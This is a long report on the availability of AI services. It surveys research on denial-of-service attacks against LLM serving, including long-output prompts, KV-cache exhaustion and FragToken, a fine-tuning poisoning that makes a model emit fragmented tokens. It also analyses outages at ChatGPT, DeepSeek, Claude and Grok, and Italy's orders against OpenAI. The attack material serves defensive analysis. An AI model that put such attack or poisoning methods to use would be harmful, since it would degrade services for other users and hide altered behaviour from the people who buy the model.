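The inputs also worked poorly on models they weren't designed for. When Li and colleagues sent inputs found for one DeepSeek model to other models, including several based on the same underlying Llama model, most answers stayed below 800 tokens. The inputs worked better on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. An attacker may therefore have to repeat the search for each new model, although at these prices that isn't much of an obstacle.

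The abstract also reports that the attack cut a service's throughput to as little as 1% of normal, or stopped it completely. Li and colleagues measured these collapses on servers that they ran or had permission to use, not on the commercial services the abstract mentions just before. They sent commercial models only a limited number of trial queries, within the published usage rules.

One of those servers had four RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer model from 2018, and ran an 8-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues sent it ten hostile requests a minute, a rate that an ordinary request limit might allow. Each took about four minutes, so the number in progress soon reached:

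10 per minute × 4 minutes = 40

By about the 80th request, the server had run out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

This server was unusually weak. It slowed down even when Li and colleagues capped every answer at 256 tokens, which comes to only 43 tokens a second from the attacker:

10 × 256 ÷ 60 ≈ 43

The shop's ordinary answers are about twice that long, so ten ordinary customers a minute might have slowed it just as much. Its server also ran on Transformers, a general-purpose library, rather than a dedicated serving engine such as vLLM. But old hardware can't be the whole explanation, because a second server, with eight of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and a 70-billion-parameter model, also collapsed after several dozen requests when its only protection was software that looked for repeated text.

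### A model altered before delivery

The third route needs no hostile requests. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who interferes with a model's training can make it use more energy and time on every input. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on language models that is hard to notice in the text.

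In one scenario, a company hires a contractor to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular use. The contractor returns a model that writes normal sentences in unusually small pieces, called tokens. The word "beautiful" is usually one token, but a model can also produce it from seven smaller ones, and the reader sees the same word. In one example, the sentence "She is as beautiful as a rainbow" takes 19 tokens instead of 8, so the GPU needs more than twice as many steps.

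*FragToken* altered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, everyday physical reasoning and science questions. On average, the models used 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens as their text required. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers left the ratio at 1.00. Average accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on three models and rose on the fourth. Mathematics scores fell by three to six points on all four, which a careful buyer might notice but could easily blame on the fine-tuning.

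In a separate test with 50 ordinary queries, the altered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long per answer. The visible text was 10% shorter.

The attack also avoids a weakness of attacks that depend on hostile requests, which is that normal traffic dilutes them. If one request in ten is hostile and costs ten times as much as usual, the average cost per request is:

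0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 times normal

When hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic, the altered model raised average generation time by 2.56 times, because it affected everyone's requests. None of the seven other attacks in the comparison raised it by more than 1.88 times.

Five existing detection methods flagged 18% of the altered model's responses and 22% of the original's, so they did not help detect the attack. Those methods look for strange inputs, repeated text or signs of looping. A company could instead catch this attack by passing each finished answer through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and comparing the count with the number of tokens the model generated. *FragToken* used the ratio of the two counts to measure its attack, and the unaltered models scored 1.00.

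The team measured the time per answer but not the delay to other users, who would probably wait longer on a busy server because extra tokens take up memory as well as time. Suppose someone altered the Qwen3-8B model from the earlier example in this way. The L40S card can hold about 360 requests of 500 tokens. If half of each request is the answer, and answers grow 2.56 times, each request needs 890 tokens and only about 200 requests fit. The shop would lose over 40% of its capacity even though no request was malicious. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's definitions, this would be a supply-chain problem, not a denial of service.

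### Why long answers may not delay anyone else

Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, a different group from the *FragToken* team, raised the main objection to calling these attacks denial of service. In February 2026, they reported that attacks designed to produce long answers barely affected other users of a modern serving engine.

In one test, Qwen3-8B ran in vLLM on one L40S card, with up to 16 requests in progress at once. LoopLLM generated between half and three-quarters of the requests. Normal users' average time to first token rose by about 3% to 5.7%, which is less than a hundredth of a second on a normal wait of 0.15 seconds.

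Continuous batching explains the result, because the scheduler doesn't wait for the longest answer to finish. An endless answer occupies one of the 16 places while the other 15 keep opening up as shorter requests finish, so the attacker mostly slows down their own request.

Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the average extra wait that one hostile request causes a normal one. If B is the number of places, then:

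**extra wait ≤ time to process the hostile prompt ÷ B**

With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to process, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the hostile answer, so a 100,000-token answer should delay the next user no more than a 100-token one.

But the formula holds only under two conditions. There must be no shortage of memory, and the share of the system's capacity in use must stay below 1 − 1/B, or 93.75% with 16 places. Long answers make both conditions harder to meet. Suppose one request arrives every second and takes ten seconds to answer, so that ten of the 16 places are busy on average. If half the requests now take 100 seconds, the server needs:

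0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 places

It has only 16, so a queue forms and keeps growing. The formula doesn't include answer length, although answer length largely determines whether the formula applies. The small delays in the LoopLLM test suggest that the server still had spare capacity.

Even then, the isolation wasn't perfect. The requests still shared the GPU's memory, so once an answer had started, each token took about 7% longer to appear. Few people would notice the difference.

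### When the shared memory runs out

Wang and colleagues then tested what happens when the first condition fails, using an attack they designed to fill the KV cache with long answers and keep it close to full. On one card, normal users' average time to first token rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds with Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds with Google's Gemma3-12B. Wang and colleagues report these as 75-fold and 742-fold increases. The increase for a third model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, was 68-fold.

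The protection disappears because vLLM, by default, admits requests in the order they arrive. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits too, including those that would fit. The GPU may have spare computing power while they wait.

A second effect slows requests that are already running. When memory is nearly full, a little extra text can make vLLM evict one of them, and the server then has to repeat a lot of work. With Qwen3-8B, the average time between tokens rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds.

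Long waits were common with Gemma3-12B, while with Qwen3-8B a small group of users waited far longer than the rest. The slowest 1% of normal requests to Qwen waited about 400 seconds or more. They account for at least 4 of the 11 seconds in Qwen's average, so many other users must have waited much less. With Gemma, the slowest 1% waited about 168 seconds or more, less than twice the average. A provider that monitored only the average could easily misjudge the Qwen incident.

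These results also weaken the claim that attacks based on long answers are ineffective. Wang and colleagues ran three earlier attacks of that kind in the same tests. One, ExtendAttack, raised the average wait on the small DeepSeek model from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, compared with 5.31 seconds for the basic version of the new attack. On SGLang, another serving engine, LoopLLM delayed Gemma users more than the new attack did. Wang and colleagues think this is because SGLang reserves memory in advance for text a request may never produce. The state of the memory seems to matter more than the type of attack, which would also explain why the *ThinkTrap* servers failed.

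The 75-fold and 742-fold delays come from a setting that favoured the attacker. vLLM ran with its default settings, all users shared one pool of memory with no individual quotas, and nothing filtered the requests. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight cards, the same attack failed. It also failed against Llama-3.1-8B, which they attribute to that model's shorter length limit and tendency to end answers early.

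Wang and colleagues never attacked a commercial service. For ethical reasons, they only observed two copies of a much larger Qwen model in production, working with an industry partner. Large providers spread traffic over many machines, can limit how much each customer uses, and may process small requests before large ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures weaken the attack, but they didn't test how much more hostile traffic it would take to overcome them. The figure of 742 therefore can't predict the effect on ChatGPT or Claude.

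It's more relevant to a small company that runs an open model on one or two cards with default settings, as the shop might. In a simulation based on real traffic records, the attack cost 40% less when ordinary users were already filling much of the memory, so a test on a quiet night would make the service look safer than it is.

### Cost and delay need separate measurements

The Gemma tests show how far apart the two effects can be. The costs are what the attacker would have paid for the tokens, and the cost per request is the total divided by the number of requests:

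| Hostile traffic | Requests | Total cost | Cost per request | Normal users' average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | None | 0.13 s |
| Engorgio, an earlier attack | 2,221 | $0.83 | 0.04 cents | 0.13 s |
| LoopLLM | 899 | $0.71 | 0.08 cents | 3.46 s |
| ExtendAttack | 684 | $0.68 | 0.10 cents | 10.55 s |
| Memory attack, plain-text prompts | 302 | $0.67 | 0.22 cents | 97.83 s |
| Memory attack, ExtendAttack prompts | 555 | $0.46 | 0.08 cents | 104.50 s |

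Ranking the attacks by cost would almost reverse their ranking by how long they delayed normal users. The last attack cost almost the same per request as LoopLLM and less in total, but it made normal users wait 30 times as long. Engorgio's traffic was the most expensive and caused no delay.

An attack can also be expensive for one customer without putting much load on the provider. The poisoned page in the Mars example would cost the shop $512 a day, but the extra load would be trivial for a provider of OpenAI's size. The load averages about 7,100 tokens a minute, while a single customer in the highest usage tier may use 40 million.

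A company therefore needs separate tests for cost and delay. To test cost, it should count all the tokens that a request generates, including hidden reasoning, and compare the price with that of an ordinary request. To test delay, it should send ordinary and expensive requests at the same time, at a realistic level of traffic, and record how long the ordinary ones wait, reporting the slowest 1% as well as the average. A multiplier from a research paper means little unless the reader knows whether it describes cost or delay.

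A higher bill with no delay fits OWASP's denial of wallet, and also MITRE's cost harvesting if the attacker intended the loss. NIST's definition of an availability breakdown excludes that case but includes the memory attack, even though the hostile traffic cost less than a dollar. OWASP's unbounded consumption covers both, so a company that uses it should record cost and delay in separate fields to distinguish a $512 bill from a 98-second wait.

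Often, no single company can see both the cost and the delay. If the shop buys access to GPT-6 Astra, it can see its own bill, but only OpenAI can see whether other customers are waiting. If the shop runs its own GPUs, it has to measure both. It should test the delay on a separate copy of the chatbot, because a successful attack would take the chatbot offline for real customers.

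## Outages at ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok

The researchers always knew who was sending the hostile requests in the laboratory tests, but in a real outage nobody knows at first who is sending them, if anyone is. Users see an error message, engineers see falling traffic or failing machines, and the company may later publish a full explanation, a two-word one or none. Three well-known outages had very different stated causes, and there is less evidence for each than the headlines suggested.

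### ChatGPT, November 2023

On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed repeatedly. OpenAI wrote on its status page that it was dealing with "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". The machines in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack are often hijacked home routers and cameras. They don't need to send prompts that take a lot of compute, because their traffic can fill the network connection or overload the web servers before the model generates any tokens.

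OpenAI described traffic that looked like an attack but did not explicitly say that someone had attacked the service. Legitimate use also added to the load. OpenAI had announced a set of new features two days earlier, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that demand was far above expectations and would probably make the service unstable.

A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for the outage on Telegram and gave OpenAI's links with Israel as one of its reasons. The group was capable of causing it, since Microsoft had confirmed that the same group disrupted its services with floods of web requests that June. But anyone can claim responsibility for an outage that is already in the news, so a message naming the target and the hour in advance would have been much better evidence.

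In October 2024, US prosecutors announced charges against two Sudanese brothers whom they accused of running the group and launching more than 35,000 attacks. Even a conviction for running the group wouldn't by itself prove that its traffic caused this outage, and OpenAI didn't confirm the claim. An attack is likely, and the group's involvement is plausible but unproven.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

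DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. By 27 January, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. That day, the company said it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in.

The best public evidence of an attack on DeepSeek came from XLab, a research group at QAX, a Chinese security company that sells protection against such attacks. XLab reported that attackers first used reflection, sending small queries to other people's servers under the victim's address so that the much larger replies went to the victim. They later switched to floods of web requests, and by 30 January two botnets (networks of hijacked machines) had joined in. Researchers can watch the orders sent to a botnet, so this is good evidence that people tried to take DeepSeek offline. It is weaker evidence that they succeeded, because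 the orders don't show how much of the traffic got through.

The evidence for a capacity shortage is at least as strong as the evidence for an attack. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues blame such a shortage, and on 6 February DeepSeek stopped API customers from adding credit to their accounts, citing a lack of server resources. An attack in January would not explain why the company was refusing customers' payments ten days later.

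Limiting registrations fits either explanation, because it would help equally whether attackers were creating accounts in bulk or too many real people were signing up. It does nothing against a reflection flood, because the sender doesn't need an account.

An attack and a surge in customer demand most likely both contributed to DeepSeek's outage. The company's notice gave no figures, but DeepSeek could settle how much each contributed by publishing how many web requests reached its servers and how many tokens its GPUs generated over that week. If requests rose a hundredfold while tokens barely changed, the attack caused the outage, whereas if both rose together, the cause was mostly customer demand.

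DeepSeek's web service and API partly failed on 14 October 2026, and the company was still looking for the cause when International Business Times' *DeepSeek Down?* (2026) appeared. The article also shows that outage statistics can be unreliable. It quotes a tracker that counted 12 incidents in 30 days, totalling 67 minutes of disruption, but then says the longest lasted about three hours. The tracker may give partial outages less weight, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

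### How often attackers flood AI companies

In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, said that DDoS attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% from August to September. It counted 8.3 million DDoS attacks of all kinds on its network during the quarter.

Cloudflare sells protection against DDoS attacks, so it benefits when AI companies worry about them. The bigger problem is that a monthly percentage doesn't show how much traffic there was, so even a modest September could be a large rise from a quiet August. "As much as" also suggests that the figure is a maximum, and Cloudflare was counting traffic that it had blocked. The figure is decent evidence that attackers are interested in AI companies, but it can't be used to estimate how many outages they cause.

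On 18 November 2025, a failure on Cloudflare's network made ChatGPT, Claude and many other sites unreachable for many people. A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection software, and the software couldn't load the larger file. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an enormous DDoS attack, which is a good reason to be cautious about blaming attackers for an outage.

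A defence also contributed to an OpenAI outage on 23 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that an infrastructure provider's maintenance system extended a routine job to the wrong network devices and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. Errors began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, and the service first recovered at 11:16. The provider's automatic DDoS protection then activated in further regions and dropped traffic, causing a second wave of failures. OpenAI had to get the provider to lift the protection, and the service fully recovered at about 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the errors began.

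Customers couldn't have known any of this at the time, so those who had to classify the event that morning would have been guessing. OpenAI opened a public incident at 8:36 a.m., 52 minutes after the errors began. According to BTW Media, almost two hours later it still hadn't disclosed the cause, the region or the provider's name.

### Three services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, all failed within an hour and a half of one another. Walker (2026) writes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down together.

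| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, resolved by 16:55 after more errors | A "routing error" |

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were disrupted at the same time for at least 34 minutes and possibly as long as 93, depending on when OpenAI's second period of errors began. The start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, which calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, although the times it lists show Claude failing seven minutes earlier. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of Grok's outage as three hours and 37 minutes. The times for OpenAI's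 routing error come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

Some people also reported problems with Google's Gemini, and a few outlets described a four-way outage. CircleID found that Google had not acknowledged any problem and that its service history listed no Gemini incident for that day, so Gemini doesn't belong in the table.

The severity labels don't help much in comparing the three. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log with an AI-written summary, lists the incident as minor while describing ChatGPT's website as completely inaccessible. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists Anthropic's incident as major, although it affected three models: Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

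### Whether Memphis explains the other two

SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The company didn't name the partners or disclose what had failed. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it rents a lot of computing power in Memphis.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes a Memphis data centre that it estimates has computing power equal to 276,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. SpaceXAI owns the site's chips, and Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity. This arrangement and the seven-minute gap between the two failures make a shared cause look likely.

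However, Grok may not run in that building. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company rented out Colossus 1 because it had trouble connecting it to its other data centres. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, a failure confined to that site should have stopped Claude but not Grok. But according to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Willison (2026), the contract gives Anthropic access to capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". A failure at the second site, or in power or network equipment that serves both, could have hit both companies.

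The recovery times don't show whether the Claude and Grok outages were linked. Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, which could mean that the faults were separate or that Anthropic moved its traffic to other suppliers. ITPro notes that Anthropic also relies on Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft. Only three Claude models failed, which could be because they ran mainly in Memphis or because a bad software update reached only them. Fifteen minutes after its first public notice, Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause, so it knew much more than the phrase "infrastructure issue" conveyed. A link between Claude's outage and Memphis is more likely than not, but neither Anthropic nor Grok's operator confirmed one in the reports that followed.

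The case for including OpenAI is much weaker. Its problems started 80 minutes after Claude's, and the company named a different cause. In September 2026, ChatGPT users reported error 404, which means the server can't find the page. An overloaded service usually returns a different code or keeps people waiting, so the 404s fit a routing error better than the theory, suggested by some people on X, that users locked out of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A similar shift of users may have happened on a smaller scale in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity failed on the same day and Perplexity blamed a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

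"Routing error" is vague because engineers would use it for a failure that began at a supplier or one that began inside OpenAI. In the July outage, routes were lost in an outside provider's network. In another outage that OpenAI has explained, a configuration update changed the routing to an internal service in a way that the service's current version couldn't handle, and people couldn't log in. A customer can't tell from the September statement alone which kind of failure it describes.

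CircleID, citing checks by Ars Technica, adds that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare hadn't reported major incidents at the time. This makes a large failure at one of them unlikely, but a failure at a smaller supplier unknown to the public remains possible.

### Depending on a few computing providers

Whatever happened that morning, the Memphis contract shows how concentrated the supply of computing has become. Anthropic rents machines from SpaceXAI, its competitor, so the two companies are not fully independent suppliers, though a business that used Grok as a backup for Claude might reasonably have thought they were.

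The contract is itself a risk to availability. In the version Willison quotes, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, under two agreements. The earliest either side can give notice is January 2027 for the first agreement and March for the second. SpaceX could therefore withdraw a large part of Claude's capacity from April 2027 by giving notice, without any fault, attack or breach of contract. None of the threat categories described so far covers this well, though ENISA's 2009 "loss of governance" comes close.

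Customers experience these outages as one problem. Duke University's IT office recorded the Claude and OpenAI failures in a single incident titled *AI - Confirmed Service Issue* (2026), which was sensible for a help desk. It closed the incident at 18:33 UTC, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI declared its part resolved.

### Ookla's count of bad days

Ookla, the company that runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, has tried to measure whether AI services are becoming less reliable, which one morning with three failures can't show. Its analysis, summarised in Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), covers 471 days of US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counts a "high-signal disruption day" for a service when people file more than ten times as many reports about it as on its own median day over the whole period.

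Ookla counted 6 such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. These are service-days, so two services with trouble on the same date count as two. The 51 make up about 14% of that quarter's 360 service-days (four services over 90 days).

Claude accounts for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. This doesn't mean that Claude was twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT, because Claude's number of users didn't stay steady. Ookla measures each service against its own median because otherwise the service with the most users would nearly always have the most bad days, but this method works well only if each service's number of users stays fairly steady.

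According to Ookla, Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and a sustained level of them only from mid-July. That leaves about 196 quiet days and 275 busier ones. The median of 471 days is the 236th when they are ranked from fewest reports to most. If the quiet days all rank lowest, the median is:

236 − 196 = the 40th quietest of the 275 busier days

Claude's major disruptions are therefore measured against one of its calmest days since it became popular. If that day had 50 reports, the threshold would be 500. If the number of users then grew fivefold, an ordinary day would bring 250 reports, and a day with just over twice that many would count as a major disruption. ChatGPT was already popular at the start of the period, so its reports must still rise roughly tenfold above an ordinary day's to count.

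The method also does not account for the size of an event. ChatGPT drew about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025 and had four of the five largest days in the data. Each of those days counts once, the same as a day on which Claude narrowly passed a much lower threshold. A twenty-minute failure can count the same as one that lasts all day.

Even so, Claude's growth doesn't fully explain the rise. The other three services had 12 high-disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, at least double their count a year earlier, when all four services together had six. These numbers are small enough that one bad fortnight could change them a lot. But ChatGPT's median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025, which Ookla reads as a sign of better reliability.

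Downdetector relies on people to notice and report problems, so it misses API errors that reach a shop's software at night when nobody is watching. People also can't tell where a fault lies, so a failure at a cloud company can appear as a problem with a chatbot. Ookla cites Amazon's database failure of 20 October 2025 and a failure in Azure's traffic-routing service nine days later as examples of failures that affected AI users. Downdetector's count is best used to track one service over time, and only when adjusted for how fast that service is growing.

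### What each outage would be called

The category depends on the cause, so several of these events need an "if":

| Event | Cloud Security Alliance | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 2023, if it was a DDoS attack | Denial of Service | Unbounded Consumption only if the flood reached the model | Denial of AI Service | SC-5; outside the AI attack taxonomy if the flood hit only the network |
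| DeepSeek 2025, if it was genuine demand | No good fit | Arguably Unbounded Consumption | None | SC-5, through capacity planning |
| ChatGPT 2026, if the routing error was internal | Model Failure | None | None | CP-10, recovery |
| Claude 2026, if Memphis was the cause | Model Failure or Insecure Supply Chain, neither a good fit | None | None | GOVERN 6.2, failures at suppliers |
| OpenAI, July 2026, second wave | The same two, with the same problem | None | None | GOVERN 6.2 |

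NIST's general control catalogue and its advice on suppliers apply in every row, mainly because they don't require anyone to identify an attacker. ATLAS applies only in the first row, so a company that used ATLAS alone to classify its outages would have no entry for most of the table.

The July outage is the hardest to classify. Software designed to stop denial-of-service attacks blocked legitimate users, and OpenAI's description of the outage gives no sign of an attacker, so it can't be a Denial of Service under the Cloud Security Alliance's definitions. But the person who has to prevent a repeat is probably whoever manages DDoS protection, and grouping the outage with hardware failures would send it to someone else.

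A company can avoid much of this by recording effect and cause in separate fields. The effect is known within minutes, for example "no answers from Claude Opus 5, 13:23 to 16:16 UTC". The cause field should give a date, the source of the explanation and the strength of the evidence, and it must allow "unknown". For the Claude outage on 3 September, an accurate entry would read "infrastructure issue, according to Anthropic; possibly Memphis, unconfirmed".

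## Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. As a result, people there couldn't use ChatGPT for about four weeks, although nothing was wrong with OpenAI's servers. The block lasted roughly a hundred times as long as OpenAI's outage of July 2026.

### The order of 30 March 2023

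The order fits on a page or two. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, which sets two machine translations of it side by side, shows four grounds:

- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no suitable legal basis for using personal data to train its models. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lists six possible bases, including consent, a contract and the company's "legitimate interest".
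- What ChatGPT wrote about people wasn't always true.
- Nobody checked users' ages, although OpenAI's terms required them to be at least 13.

News of the data leak of 20 March prompted the Garante's investigation, but the order doesn't rely on the leak, which became a formal charge only in January 2024. People often add the leak as a fifth ground because the Garante's public statement mentioned it, as AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported.

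The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an emergency procedure. Il Foglio (2023) noted that it would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month, which the board did on 8 April. Carlo Blengino objected, in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), that the order gave no reason why the matter was too urgent for the board to meet. The criticism is fair, since the closest the order comes to a reason is its mention of children receiving unsuitable answers, and ChatGPT had already been public for four months.

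### How a limit on data became an outage

The order against ChatGPT imposed an immediate "temporary limitation" on OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. It did not require a shutdown, but OpenAI could not answer users in Italy without processing their account details and whatever they typed, so in practice it had to stop serving them. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy as a result. If OpenAI had ignored the order, it would have risked criminal penalties and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

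A missing legal basis led to an order, which led to an outage in Italy. A monitoring system outside Italy would have shown a healthy service throughout, and more GPUs or a second data centre would have made no difference.

The block also did little about one of the Garante's objections, which was that ChatGPT had been trained on data about people who had never used it. Blocking users in Italy didn't remove that data from the training set, and someone in France could still ask the model about those people.

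### What brought ChatGPT back

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April and got one two days later. On 11 April, the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions and promised to suspend the limitation once OpenAI met the first seven, with a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) announced the service's return that evening. The main changes were:

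- a privacy notice that covered training, with a link where people could read it before registering
- a form for asking OpenAI to stop using one's data or to delete it
- a stated legal basis for training, legitimate interest, with a way for users to keep their conversations out of it
- an age gate that asked new users for a date of birth, refused those under 13, and had those aged 13 to 17 confirm that a parent agreed.

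OpenAI couldn't reliably correct false statements about people. The Garante had allowed for this by accepting deletion where correction was technically impossible.

The age gate was weak because a child could type any date of birth. It was also looser than the condition, which required OpenAI to exclude everyone who gave an age under 18. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the order with getting OpenAI to deploy age verification within weeks, but only the date-of-birth question came that fast. OpenAI added verification by an outside company, Yoti, in the autumn. Yoti could estimate age from a selfie or check an identity document.

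ChatGPT returned to Italy before anyone had decided whether OpenAI's training was lawful. The Garante said in its press release *ChatGPT* (2023) that meeting the conditions would remove the urgency behind its order, but that its investigation would continue.

### The €15 million fine

The investigation ended with a decision dated 2 November 2024, which the Garante announced on 20 December. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) divides the fine like this:

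| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Legal basis, information and age checks, taken together | €9,000,000 |
| Failing to run the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failing to report the data leak to the Garante | €320,000 |

The total was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover.

**Legal basis.** The Garante found only that OpenAI couldn't prove it had chosen a legal basis for training on personal data before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's lawyers began documenting one on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The Garante left the question of whether legitimate interest is a sufficient basis to the Irish authority.

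OpenAI replied that the GDPR didn't apply on launch day. It argued that ChatGPT was then a free research preview in English from a company with no European office, and that the law began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante answered that offering a service depends on what the company does, regardless of when users find it. The Garante had the better argument overall, because OpenAI could have excluded Europe from the launch, just as it blocked Italy four months later. OpenAI did have a point, since the European guidelines rely on signs that a company means to serve people in the EU, such as advertising there, and worldwide availability is weak evidence of that.

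To show that it had informed people, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and other publications about its work, and to a pop-up warning that its trainers might review conversations. The Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would look for research papers. It also noted that the privacy policy was only in English and referred vaguely to improving the services. The pop-up is a partial defence, but only with regard to users, since people who never opened ChatGPT would not have seen it.

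OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires a company to verify users' ages. The Garante dropped a charge about children's consent because OpenAI relied on a contract with its users instead of consent. But OpenAI's terms required a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17, and without any age check, it couldn't show that its contracts with those users were valid.

A bug in an open-source library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. OpenAI took the service offline to fix the bug, so the leak also caused an outage. OpenAI notified the Irish authority within the 72-hour limit and assumed that it would inform the other countries' authorities. But OpenAI's Irish subsidiary didn't exist until the next day, and a company with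 no EU establishment has to notify the authority in every affected member state.

The last of the April conditions required OpenAI to run a campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview, bought space in two papers and put up a web page without clearing the content first. The Garante also thought the campaign was too short and too small. The fine for this was almost eighteen times the fine for the unreported leak, which makes sense only because the Garante had lifted the block on the strength of these conditions.

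The Garante did not fine OpenAI for ChatGPT's false statements. It considered that problem still unresolved when the Irish regulator took over in February 2024, and also referred it there.

### What controls could and couldn't have fixed

| Ground | What OpenAI could have done in advance | What would still have been in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Publish an Italian notice that covers training and non-users | Very little |
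| Legal basis | Write and date an assessment before launch, and offer a way to object | Whether legitimate interest allows training on data from the web |
| Accuracy | Warn users, handle complaints, and block false claims about a named person | How accurate the law expects a text generator to be |
| Age checks | Ask for a date of birth and a parent's permission | Whether the company must verify the answers |
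| Data leak | Test for the bug, and keep a list of every authority to notify | Very little while OpenAI had no EU establishment |
| Campaign | Get written approval before publishing | Whether the scale was sufficient |

Most of the controls in the middle column take little work. A lawyer could have written the assessment and the notice before the launch, and the list of authorities would take an afternoon. These controls wouldn't have guaranteed that OpenAI was acting lawfully, but they would have removed much of the case for an emergency order. OpenAI restored its service by adopting controls from that column, while the biggest questions in the right-hand column remained open.

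Accuracy is the hardest requirement to meet. OpenAI said no language model can be completely accurate and that it had always warned users about errors. A European task force on ChatGPT partly agreed, since the purpose of the training isn't necessarily to provide accurate information. But it also thought users would probably believe the answers, and that a warning doesn't release a company from the accuracy principle. OpenAI could filter out a false claim about a person after a complaint, but it couldn't promise that the model would never invent another. If the law requires that, the only effective control is to withhold the service.

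### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision that imposed the fine because the wrong authority had made it.

The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for companies that operate across borders. If a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads the case. The dates decided the matter:

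| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up its Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally charges OpenAI |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority becomes the lead |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts the fine |

The Garante argued that Ireland had taken over jurisdiction only for *continuing* violations, and that Italy could still punish those that had ended before February 2024, such as a missed report or a late assessment. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, any pending case moves when a company establishes itself in the EU, unless the authority has already made a final decision. The Garante hadn't made one by 15 February.

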